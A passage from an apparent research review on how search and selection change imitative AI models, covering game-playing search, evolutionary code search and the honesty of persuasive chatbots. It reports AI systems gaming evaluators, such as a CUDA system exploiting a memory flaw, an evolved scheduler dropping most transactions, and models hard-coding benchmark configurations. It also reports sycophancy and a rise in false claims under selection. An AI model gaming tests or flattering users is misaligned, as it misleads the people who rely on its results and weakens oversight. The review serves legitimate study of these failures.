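The version of Allie that imitated a 2500-rated player in every game was too strong for weak opponents but couldn't match strong ones. Only the version with human-like thinking times played at the level of a 2500-rated player, and it learned entirely from human games. Search raised the overall share of moves predicted correctly from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement came from the moves of players rated 2300 and above. The opponents knew they were playing a bot, so the study does not show that Allie could pass for a person.

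Better imitation can achieve more than this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network less than a quarter of Allie's size that predicts 57.1% of moves on the same test positions without search. Search may therefore have improved earlier models partly by making up for weak imitation.

Search still improves move prediction for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts from a frozen Maia-3, takes the 16 moves it rates most likely, and uses a small extra network to adjust their probabilities. Two versions of the extra network had the same training, except that only one received Stockfish's scores for those moves. The scores reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. In a similar experiment on Go, the gain was about 2% for professionals and essentially zero for strong amateurs. The gain for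 professionals was about the same in games from 2014–15 as in games from 2025, so it does not seem to come from professionals copying computers. In the chess data, Carlson also had to remove many accounts, because 76–98% of the raw data above 3000 came from engines or from accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules.

Matilda uses search differently from the other systems. It takes Stockfish's scores as evidence about what a person would do, and the extra network learns from human games when people find the better move and when they don't. Stockfish is far stronger than any person, so a program that always played its top-scoring moves would not play like a human.

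### Diplomacy

Ordinary tree search assumes that players take turns and can see everything. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe by writing orders secretly and revealing them at the same time, so each player's best orders depend on what the others are writing. Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL-hedge for this situation and tested it on the version without negotiation.

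The program first uses an imitative model to propose up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. It then simulates the turn hundreds of times. Each time, every player draws a set of orders from its current distribution, a value function learned from human games scores the outcome, and the program updates its record of how well each alternative would have done. Over many rounds, each player's distribution approaches

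$$\pi(a) \propto \text{prior}(a)\,e^{\,\text{average value}(a)/\lambda}.$$

This is the exponentially tilted distribution again, except that each player's values now depend on what the other six do. Jacob and colleagues prove that in the long run the KL divergence from the prior is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 10 nats when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is effectively no restriction, and the list of 30 candidates probably does more to keep play human-like.

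The researchers had one searching program play against six copies of the imitative model, where an equal share of the points would be 14.3%. With λ at 0.1, the program took 21.1% and predicted human orders as well as the imitative model did. With λ at 0.001, it took 52.7% but predicted human orders less well. Removing the penalty lowered its score to 46.5% and reduced its predictive accuracy still further. A small penalty presumably helps because it applies to all seven simulated players, which makes the simulated opponents more like the real ones. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

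### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. A team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Hints work only if both players interpret them the same way, so a clever but unfamiliar move can mislead a partner.

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitative model on about 236,000 two-player games. Their search estimates the value of each legal move by simulating the rest of the game, with the imitative model playing both hands. It then multiplies the prior by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, as in Diplomacy. Useful values of λ are larger here because scores go up to 25.

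| Penalty λ | Human moves predicted | Average score of two such programs together |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.2 |

As the penalty shrinks, the program predicts people less well but scores higher, up to a point. With no penalty, it plays very differently from people and scores lower than with λ at 2. Each program assumes that its partner plays like the imitative model, and that assumption is badly wrong when there is no penalty. With a heavy penalty (λ at 10), the program predicted people at least as well as imitation alone did, and the average score still rose from 8.8 to 15.2. Jacob and colleagues examined the games and found that the penalized search avoided many of the imitator's blunders while keeping its human-like conventions for giving hints.

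Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the approach with people in a follow-up, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their program also used reinforcement learning, so it was no longer just search over a frozen imitation model. It averaged 17.2 points with 56 volunteers of mixed skill, while human experts paired with the same volunteers averaged 14.5. A rival program, trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty, averaged 16.7. In a second experiment with expert partners, the penalized program scored 22.2 and the rival 21.2. Both differences between the two programs could be due to chance.

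Both programs had averaged about 23 points with the simulated partners they trained with, but about 17 with the volunteers. Some of the volunteers were beginners, but the drop is still a reason for caution about the scorer. Hanabi's rules define the score exactly, but the value of a move also depends on how a partner will react, which a program can only estimate from its model of people.

### Move 37

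AlphaGo's search went much further from human play. Its prior came from a network that predicted human experts' moves, but its value function was trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, later reported that AlphaGo's model of human play had given a person about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing that move. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous for its creativity.

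By the earlier rule of thumb, a search would need about 10,000 playouts before it tried such a move, so the 50-playout searches in the chess and Go experiments would almost certainly have missed it. Once a long search has tried the move and found it clearly better than the rest, the penalty does little to stop the search from choosing it. A long search would also choose a bad move if the value function overrated it by enough. Move 37 was welcome because the value function was right about it and winning was what everyone wanted from AlphaGo.

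### From human moves to human values

The main problem with scorers described in the earlier sections hardly arises in these games. The rules define who has won, and even value functions learned from human games were good enough that letting the search move further from the prior kept increasing wins in chess and Go. The programs' play eventually became less human-like, but unlike over-optimized text, it did not get worse.

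The search also optimized for what chess players want, which is to win, so it added planning that the players do themselves. This suggests that search could make a language model more like careful people when the scorer rewards what those people are trying to do, such as finding an error in a proof. It doesn't suggest the same when the scorer rewards something people would hold back from doing.

The average match with human moves can even hide such a difference. Suppose the Pac-Man player that imitates people who are nice to the ghosts has a chance to eat one on 2% of its moves. Searching for points might lower its match with human moves from 90% to 10% on those moves, while raising it by two percentage points on the other 98%. The overall match would then rise by about 0.4 percentage points, so the program would count as more human-like by the measure used in these studies, even though it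 now eats nearly every ghost it can. To detect the change, a researcher would have to look separately at the moves where niceness and points conflict.

In the chess experiment, c = 2 matched human play best, but c = 0.5 won more games. A developer who cares only about performance has a reason to choose a stronger, less human-like setting, and in a competitive market developers seem likely to do so.

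Finally, a network that makes human-like moves doesn't necessarily have the limits of the players it imitates. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input and imitates players of that strength. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, whatever rating it was imitating. When imitating players rated below 1200, the network found the best move in 14% of these positions, and retraining only its final layer raised this to 83%. So a network that plays like a beginner may still represent much of what a stronger player would notice, and a scorer that rewards strong play might bring out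 abilities that the imitated players never had.

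## Search that learns from its own scores

Evolutionary search puts scores in the model's prompt, whereas the methods described so far use them only to choose among outputs. A program prompts a frozen model for a solution, scores it, and then prompts the model for a better one, including the best solution so far and its score. After many rounds, the model may write things it would almost never have written in reply to the original request.

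### How the loop works

The task is usually to write a computer program, because another program can run the result and score it automatically. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind, works:

1. Someone supplies a program to start from and an automatic way to score programs, such as their running speed.
2. The system gives the model some of the highest-scoring programs so far as examples and asks for a new one.
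3. It runs the new program, records the score and returns to step 2.

Systems differ in what they put in the prompt. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Japanese startup Sakana AI that speeds up programs for graphics processors. Each round, the system shows several language models up to five correct programs, ordered from slowest to fastest, and collects eight proposals. It then prompts language models to check the proposals for errors and runs the four that look soundest. The ordering makes use of imitation, since the natural continuation of a series of increasingly fast programs is an even faster one.

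### Why the n-fold bound no longer covers the whole process

Best-of-n makes no kind of output more than n times as likely because all n draws come from the same prompt, and so have the same probability p of being of that kind. In an evolutionary loop, each prompt depends on what the model wrote earlier. If $p_t$ is the probability given the prompt in round t, the chance that at least one of n draws is of that kind is at most

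$$\mathbb{E}[p_1] + \mathbb{E}[p_2] + \cdots + \mathbb{E}[p_n].$$

This equals np only if the probability stays the same throughout. The later terms can be large even if p is small for the original prompt.

For example, suppose a model given only the task description writes a program that completely cheats its tests once in a million tries. Once in 1,000 tries, it writes a partial cheat, which skips some of the work and scores slightly higher than an honest program. With the partial cheat in the prompt, it writes the complete cheat once in 1,000 tries. If the model makes 2,000 independent tries, it has a 0.2% chance of writing the complete cheat at least once. If it makes them one after another in a loop, always building on the best program so far, the chance is about 59%. People use these loops because an excellent program may also be reachable through two modest improvements, and the same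 arithmetic then applies.

A weaker bound still holds. Suppose a second loop gives the model the same kind of feedback but uses a coin toss to decide whether each new program replaces the old one. For any series of proposals, the coin tosses match the scorer's decisions over K rounds with probability $1/2^K$. So no result is more than $2^K$ times as likely under the real loop as under the coin-tossing loop, or 1,024 times for ten rounds. But the model in the coin-tossing loop also reads its own earlier work and scores, so it may behave quite differently from the prior that someone tested.

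Giving up feedback would restore the original bound, and it may reduce performance less than one would expect. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same frozen model. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt must include earlier programs. With equal token use and cheating programs removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It won by 23–28% in the other three, all on a single geometry problem where small improvements kept adding up. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, so these margins may understate its advantage. Even so, best-of-n would have done nearly as well on most of these tasks, though the bound gives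 only loose protection when n is in the thousands.

### Programs that beat the evaluator

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier version of its system. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors.) *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381-fold on particular operations and a median of 1.34-fold over 250 tasks. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. Sakana admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which sometimes let programs avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The company apologised and said it had closed many of the loopholes.

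In their later paper, Lange and colleagues ran the revised system on 200 tasks from a standard benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13-fold. The average fell to 1.49-fold when they left out tasks with known flaws, because some programs had exploited those flaws to appear 50 to 120 times faster.

A single cheat can take over a search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to write programs that put database transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The three test workloads had 100 transactions each. The winning program scored 21,277 by scheduling one transaction per workload and dropping the other 297, while the best program from a method that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386. The validity check confirmed that the schedule was a proper ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it included every transaction.

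One evolutionary method found the winning cheat in two of its 40 runs, which made 8,000 proposals in total. In the follow-up on tokens, Oved and colleagues also drew 8,000 independent samples from the same model. The best scored only about a fifth as high as the cheat, so none can have used it to the same extent. This is weak evidence that feedback made the first cheat more likely. If independent samples produced the cheat at a rate of two in 8,000, a set of 8,000 would still contain none about one time in seven.

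In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached the score it produced. A program that the model had not written in 8,000 independent tries became one of its most common answers once earlier copies were in the prompt. The model's weights had not changed, and it was following the examples it was given, as a good imitator does.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger and proposes a safeguard. After a program passes its evaluation, a separate AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. The system doesn't build on programs the agent flags. This seems worth doing, but the agent is also a scorer that can be wrong, and the system can still build on exploits it misses.

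### A configuration the search never measured

Dropping transactions exploited a bug, which a better check would fix. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which accurate scores cover only some of the cases that matter.

The study used 22 tasks, all of which involve writing fast programs for Apple's graphics processors. Ten come from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each task has several configurations, such as different problem sizes. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on them separately, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model received the task description, the best program so far, and detailed results from the last attempt, and it wrote one new program. If $f_i$ is the program's speed on configuration i as a fraction of what the hardware allows, the score was

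$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3},$$

or zero if the program gave a wrong answer on any of the three. The new program replaced the old one only if it scored higher. A fourth configuration played no part in the search. Gallego measured it once, at the end.

The searches produced 53 wins, meaning programs at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. Of these, 37 (70%) were also at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration.

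In one failure, Opus 4.7 worked on a task with a number called the degree, which was 2 in every measured configuration. The model wrote special fast code for a degree of 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast with a degree of 3.

Gallego sorted the problem programs into four types.

| What went wrong | Programs |
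|---|---|
| Fast code for the measured configurations, neglected code for others | 9 |
| Wrong answers from code that the measured configurations never used | 2 |
| A method that suited the measured data but not other data | 3 |
| Special code for a held-out configuration that the task description had revealed | 4 |

The last four passed the held-out test, so they count among the 37 successes. The other two failures involved no gaming, because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration. Removing those two from the failures and adding the last four gives 18 problem programs among 53 wins, or 34%.

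A language model did the grading and Gallego reviewed it. When a second model regraded 21 programs without seeing the first grades, the two agreed on 15, so the boundaries between types are uncertain. The speed measurements don't depend on the grading.

Special-casing isn't always visible in the code or the model's reasoning. On one cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. This doubled the speed on the measured configurations, which use the routine a few times per thread. The held-out configuration uses it 15 times per thread, so the tables no longer fit in the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at about a third of its original speed. The code didn't check which configuration was running, and the held-out case didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

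### The wins that carried over

Most of the wins were real improvements. Even without the four revealed cases, 33 of the 53 carried over, some across large changes. On one task, the held-out configuration used a different elliptic curve. Opus 4.7's program ran 2.71 times as fast as the original on that curve and 2.70 times as fast on the curve used in the search. The program read the curve's parameters at run time and used the same code for any curve.

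On several tasks, one model's win failed and another's carried over. The table shows speeds relative to the original program.

| Task | Win that failed: measured, then held out | Win that carried over: measured, then held out |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (a step in cryptographic proofs) | Opus 4.7: 8.14×, 0.90× | GPT-5.5: 10.1×, 4.28× |
| Lookup argument (another such step) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 36.5×, wrong answer | GPT-5.5: 46.0×, 27.2× |
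| Binary-field multiplication | Opus 4.7: 2.10×, 0.34× | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 3.44×, 4.13× |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5: 2.95×, 0.23× | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.19×, 1.20× |

The selection rule was the same in both columns, so it did not force the programs to specialise. The failures were also spread across the models, with six each for Opus and GPT-5.5 and four for Gemini. Each model had only one run per task, so luck probably explains some of the differences.

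The Fourier transform result comes from the first of the two task sets, which *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced earlier. That paper recommends a held-out measurement as a form of oversight for automatic search that requires few resources, and the failures above support this. Someone who looked only at the search's own scores would have preferred GPT-5.5's transform to Gemini's by a wide margin.

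### Hiding the answer

Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Gallego used the mistake for a controlled test and reran all three models on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the revealing details removed.

When the details of the held-out configuration were visible, four of the nine winning programs contained special code for it. All four special cases disappeared when the details were removed. On one task, however, GPT-5.5 wrote code tuned for each of a range of sizes, including the held-out one, which is a standard size in published cryptography. That program was 20.8 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. So hiding a test configuration doesn't help much if a model can guess it from public standards.

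When the details were removed, the overall pass rate rose from seven of nine to eight of nine. Gallego emphasises one case in which the leak had apparently concealed a failure. GPT-5.5's held-out speed on a lattice cryptography task fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times when the description no longer contained the answer. But the other two models went from failing to passing on the same task, and with one run per condition, the change in GPT-5.5's speed could be chance. The disappearance of the special code is much better evidence, and it shows that the models were using the information about the test in the prompt.

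Some of this may not have been misbehaviour. One description listed two possible values for a parameter, and a human programmer might well have written separate fast code for each. Gallego accepts this when a program handles every case equally well. The other failures are harder to excuse, because the instructions called for general code. Even there, the winning programs followed the wording of the instructions by reading the parameter when they ran, but then checked whether it had the value used in the benchmark. People also tune products to pass known tests, so some of this may be human behaviour that the models learned by imitation.

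### Selection, or the model?

None of the prompts told the models to exploit the test. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produced the gaming. The experiment doesn't establish this, because in every run the model also received detailed scores and had very likely learned to pursue scores in training.

The small number of proposals suggests that the models contributed a lot. The searches made roughly 700 to 900 proposals, and at least 13 of the final programs treated known configurations specially, counting the first and last types in the table of problem programs. So at least 1–2% of proposals did this, and the true share is probably higher because many proposals never became final programs. If the models had written such code only once in 10,000 attempts, selection among so few proposals would almost never have found any.

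The models' explanations also support this. GPT-5.5 justified one special case by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The prompts also included a description of how the score worked and separate results for each configuration. A model could use that information to optimize for the test directly, which blind variation could not do.

Gallego offers a mathematical argument as well. Suppose an evaluator chooses N configurations at random and the search receives k bits of information about the results. If scores have a range B, then with probability at least 1 − β, none of the proposed programs' measured scores exceeds its true average score by more than

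$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For ten rounds with one bit each, three configurations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.33 times the range, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with feedback as detailed as the models received. Gallego also proves that inflation on this order is possible, by constructing a proposer that infers which configurations are in the test and adjusts its programs to them. The proof doesn't show that a model with no tendency to exploit a test would do the same.

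A model can also exploit flawed feedback in its prompt without a rule that keeps the better candidate, and while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could learn to game task specifications just by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts. When *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programming tasks, even recent models often failed to defend the correct programs they had written.

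All these models had training beyond imitation, and reinforcement learning is a plausible source of the tendency. The US standards agency NIST warns that models will learn unintended ways to get high rewards unless developers design training tasks carefully. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* found that models that exploit flaws in training sometimes later exploit flaws in unfamiliar settings. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases from 2026 that look deliberate, including some where the model's written reasoning explicitly discusses the test.

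An experiment could separate the effects of selection and reinforcement learning by varying the model and the selection rule independently.

| | Keep the higher-scoring program | Keep one of the two at random |
|---|---|---|
| Model with predictive training only | Would show what selection does to an imitator | Would show how often an imitator specialises anyway |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | Close to Gallego's setting | Would show what the later training adds |

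If selection is the main cause, both models should produce specialised programs in the left column and few in the right. If the later training is the main cause, the second model should produce them in both columns and the first model in neither. A third set of runs could select on the scores but leave them out of the prompt, to test whether specialisation requires the prompt to contain information about what the test measures. Pure imitators may write too few working graphics programs, so the experiment would probably need easier tasks.

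An easier first step would be to count how often specialised code appears in the models' first proposals, before selection has had any effect. This is possible because Gallego released every candidate, including the rejected ones.

### What an exact checker removes

A formal proof checker would have stopped some of these failures. It verifies every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if the steps establish the stated theorem. If the checker is sound, a search can make millions of attempts without a false proof winning. The winner's curse therefore doesn't arise for validity, and more search can only help to find a valid proof.

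Ordinary evaluators give no such guarantee, even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve often exploited the scorer when mathematicians used it. For one user, it invented a new kind of list and changed the meaning of "length". The AlphaEvolve team had a language model check each experiment for common loopholes before it began, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. With a proof checker, the system can prevent such redefinitions by fixing the statement in advance and rejecting proofs of any other statement.

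The guarantee covers only the stated property. For example, a program that always returns an empty list can be proven to produce output in ascending order. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and the transaction scheduler's check lacked this kind of condition. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) found a similar gap in a search for ways to shrink a language model's working memory. The evaluator had not checked that programs stayed within the memory budget, and the evolutionary search produced a program that exploited this.

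Gallego's results suggest roughly how much a correctness proof would miss. The cryptography tasks already compared every output with a reference answer, bit by bit, but only on the measured configurations. A proof covering all configurations would have caught the two programs that gave wrong answers on the held-out one, including a Gemini program with one constant very slightly off. It would not have caught the other 14 failures, which gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but were not usefully faster.

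The theory in the same paper is another example. The proof checker Lean verified that its 46 theorems follow from their assumptions, with two classical inequalities taken as given. But the proofs don't show whether Opus 4.7 behaves like the proposer in the theorems, which is the question that matters for the experiment.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that when a scorer covers only part of what people want, raising its score can usually make the rest worse. They call a scorer unhackable if raising its average score can never lower the average of what people really want. When a system can adopt any pattern of behaviour, including random mixtures, an unhackable scorer must be equivalent to the true goal, unless one of the two never varies. Leaving a term out of the goal therefore lets a system do better on the other terms at that term's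 expense. The theorem shows that such behaviour exists, but not that a particular search over a particular imitator will find it.

Best-of-n can select outputs that sacrifice a value missing from the score, but it is limited by how often the imitator produces such outputs. In an evolutionary loop, that limit can shift with every round because the outputs the system keeps become examples for the next. For instance, if slightly less readable proofs are slightly easier to complete, the proofs may become less readable each round. The final proof may be valid but unlike anything a mathematician would have written.

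## What selection does to honesty

Most of the experiments so far measured the quality of a system's outputs or how closely its moves matched people's. A few studies have measured honesty instead. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments on political persuasion with 42,357 adults in the UK. In these experiments, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues.

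Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A language model with web search then checked the factual claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

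In some conversations, the system chose every reply by best-of-n sampling. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move. At each turn, this model ranked 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the top one.

The second experiment gives the clearest evidence about imitative models. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, two open models that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate 100,000 general conversations. This makes them much closer to pure imitators than commercial chatbots are.

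### Selection compared with imitation

The researchers also tried to make these two models more persuasive by fine-tuning them to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tested each version with and without selection. The table shows each method's average effect in percentage points.

| | Best of 12 replies at each turn | Imitating persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
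| Shift in people's opinions | +2.32 | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Share of claims that were accurate | −2.22 | +4.89 |

Without either method, the models shifted opinions by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

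The gain in accuracy probably came from the model being imitated, so it is not good evidence that imitation protects honesty and selection erodes it. Most of the conversations in the first experiment were with GPT-4o, and about 85% of GPT-4o's claims there were accurate, compared with 77% and 71% for the two Llama models before any persuasion training. Imitating a less accurate model would presumably have made the Llama models less accurate.

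More surprisingly, copying successful conversations did so little for persuasion. This may be because imitation gives equal weight to everything in a conversation, including the parts that had nothing to do with its success. A scorer trained on how opinions changed can give more weight to the parts that changed them.

Selection made the fine-tuned models more persuasive by about as much as it did the others. If the effects on accuracy also add up, a model with both fine-tuning and selection would be more persuasive than one with neither, and about 2.7 points more accurate.

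### More claims, and less reliable ones

The scorer was trained only on the change in people's opinions, so its training did not directly reward or penalise truth. The most likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that persuasive replies contain more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, and the most persuasive one told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It was 27% more effective than just telling the model to be persuasive, and it also beat prompts that called for storytelling or moral appeals.

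When prompted to give more facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to run the study, suggests that this happens because models eventually run out of reliable facts and start to use weaker material.

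Selection had a milder effect of the same kind, adding 1.15 claims per conversation. If a conversation would otherwise have contained 5.6 claims, the average over the whole study, and a quarter of them were false, selection would raise the number of false claims from 1.4 to about 1.8. That is an increase of roughly 30%, which is more than a 2.22-point drop in accuracy might suggest. About 38% of the added claims would be false, which is consistent with AISI's explanation.

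Extra claims don't seem to explain most of the gain in persuasion, though. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The scorer must also have favoured replies for other reasons, which the study did not identify.

### Were the false claims doing the persuading?

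Two findings suggest that they weren't. In one version of the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, about as much as selection did, but persuasion fell by 0.73 points. The fall could be chance, but the 95% confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.3 points. So a similar rise in false claims did not produce anything like the gain in persuasion that selection did.

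Across all the conditions in the study, those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The estimated effect of false claims was negative in all four sets of conversations, and clearly so in two.

A scorer can therefore make a system less honest without rewarding dishonesty, just as software tests that don't check for a security hole can make that hole more common. If false claims contribute nothing to persuasion, penalizing them might restore accuracy with little loss of persuasiveness, though the study didn't test this.

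A false claim isn't necessarily a lie, either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model read an equipment log containing seven warnings and answered a question about it. The model gave the true answer, "Yes", a higher probability than "No", but sampling sometimes returned "No". The paper points out that an outside selector can also return the less probable answer, so a false report may not reflect the model's own preference. The persuasion study doesn't show whether the Llama models' false claims were mistakes they would have repeated under any questioning, but the effect on the reader is the same in both cases.

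### How far twelve candidates can move a conversation

Choosing the best of 12 once has a KL divergence of at most 1.57 nats. Divergences add up over successive choices, and the conversations lasted seven turns on average. The limit for an average conversation is therefore

$$7 \times \left(\ln 12 - \frac{11}{12}\right) \approx 11 \text{ nats}.$$

The participant's replies don't add to this, because the search doesn't choose them. A system making a single choice would have to compare about 160,000 complete conversations to reach the same limit. Under the n-fold bound, seven choices among 12 could make a particular series of replies up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) times as likely.

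The change in accuracy accounted for almost none of the divergence caused by selection, most of which was in other features of the replies. If a quarter of claims are false and selection raises that share by 2.22 percentage points, the divergence from the change in accuracy is about 0.001 nats per claim, or less than 0.01 nats for the whole conversation.

A different scorer could have selected far more false claims from the same 12 candidates. If each reply contains one claim, which is false a quarter of the time, then at least one of 12 candidates will contain a false claim 97% of the time. A scorer that always ranked false claims first would therefore make about 97% of the claims the participant read false. In the experiment the share was only about 27%, although the 11-nat figure would be the same in both cases.

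### Why commercial models changed less

Selection had a much weaker effect on commercial models, which their developers had trained extensively. In the second experiment, it made no detectable difference to the persuasiveness of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the third, with 20 candidates per turn, it added 0.80 points for GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Across both experiments, selection added an average of 0.63 points to the 9.8-point shift that occurred without it. It also hardly increased the number of claims.

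Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more consistent, which gives the scorer less to choose from. If 12 replies make nearly the same argument and use nearly the same facts, it matters little which one the system sends. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs more uniform. The scorer was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, so the reason is probably not that such replies were unfamiliar to it. But commercial models were also more persuasive to begin with, so they may have had less room to improve.

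Even for the open models, the experiment probably understates what selection can do, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, with the same persuasion strategy. The researchers expect a scorer would do better choosing among replies written with different strategies.

Uniform replies limit how much search can change a commercial model's honesty, but further training by the developer can still reduce it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to later training. The drop in accuracy was more than five times as large as the drop selection caused in the Llama models.

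### Choosing less flattering answers

Older experiments show that selection can also make a model more honest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. They sampled up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 and chose among them with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That preference model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The version of Claude 1.3 had already been trained with a preference model, so it was not a pure imitator.

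Selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The model became less likely to change its answer to a factual question when a user tentatively suggested a different one, and less likely to go along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet.

Sharma and colleagues improved the results further by starting each conversation that the preference model scored with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With the same number of draws, the modified scorer consistently chose less sycophantic replies, so the original scorer had been passing over more truthful candidates.

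The same preference model had a different effect when Anthropic used it for reinforcement learning. Claude 2 became more likely during training to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to praise arguments that users said they liked. The training started from a different model and used a different mix of prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison of search with training, but it does show that a scorer's effect on honesty depends on what it is applied to.

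### Flattery as the starting point

In a much harder test, Sharma and colleagues also told the model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each of 266 common misconceptions, and had a scorer pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer, which always picked a truthful reply if there was one, picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time.

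The two figures separate the generating model's failures from the preference model's. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, presumably none of the 4,096 replies was truthful. For about half, a truthful reply was available, but the preference model chose an untruthful one. It therefore chose a truthful reply in only about a third of the cases where one was available.

In direct comparisons, the preference model rated a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The preference model seems to have rewarded full, well-written explanations, whether they corrected the user or agreed with them.

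Human judges had a similar weakness. Crowd-workers without internet access tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of this kind would therefore not necessarily produce a more honest scorer.

Sharma and colleagues had also used search to produce the sycophantic replies in these comparisons, choosing each one from 4,096 samples with another preference model to make it as convincing as possible. Best-of-n makes an argument more convincing just as readily when its conclusion is false.

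### Predicting which way honesty will move

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how best-of-n changes any trait. Suppose a user states a false belief and the frozen model agrees with it with probability $p$. As before, let $Q$ be the fraction of the model's replies that score below a given reply. Their formula then becomes

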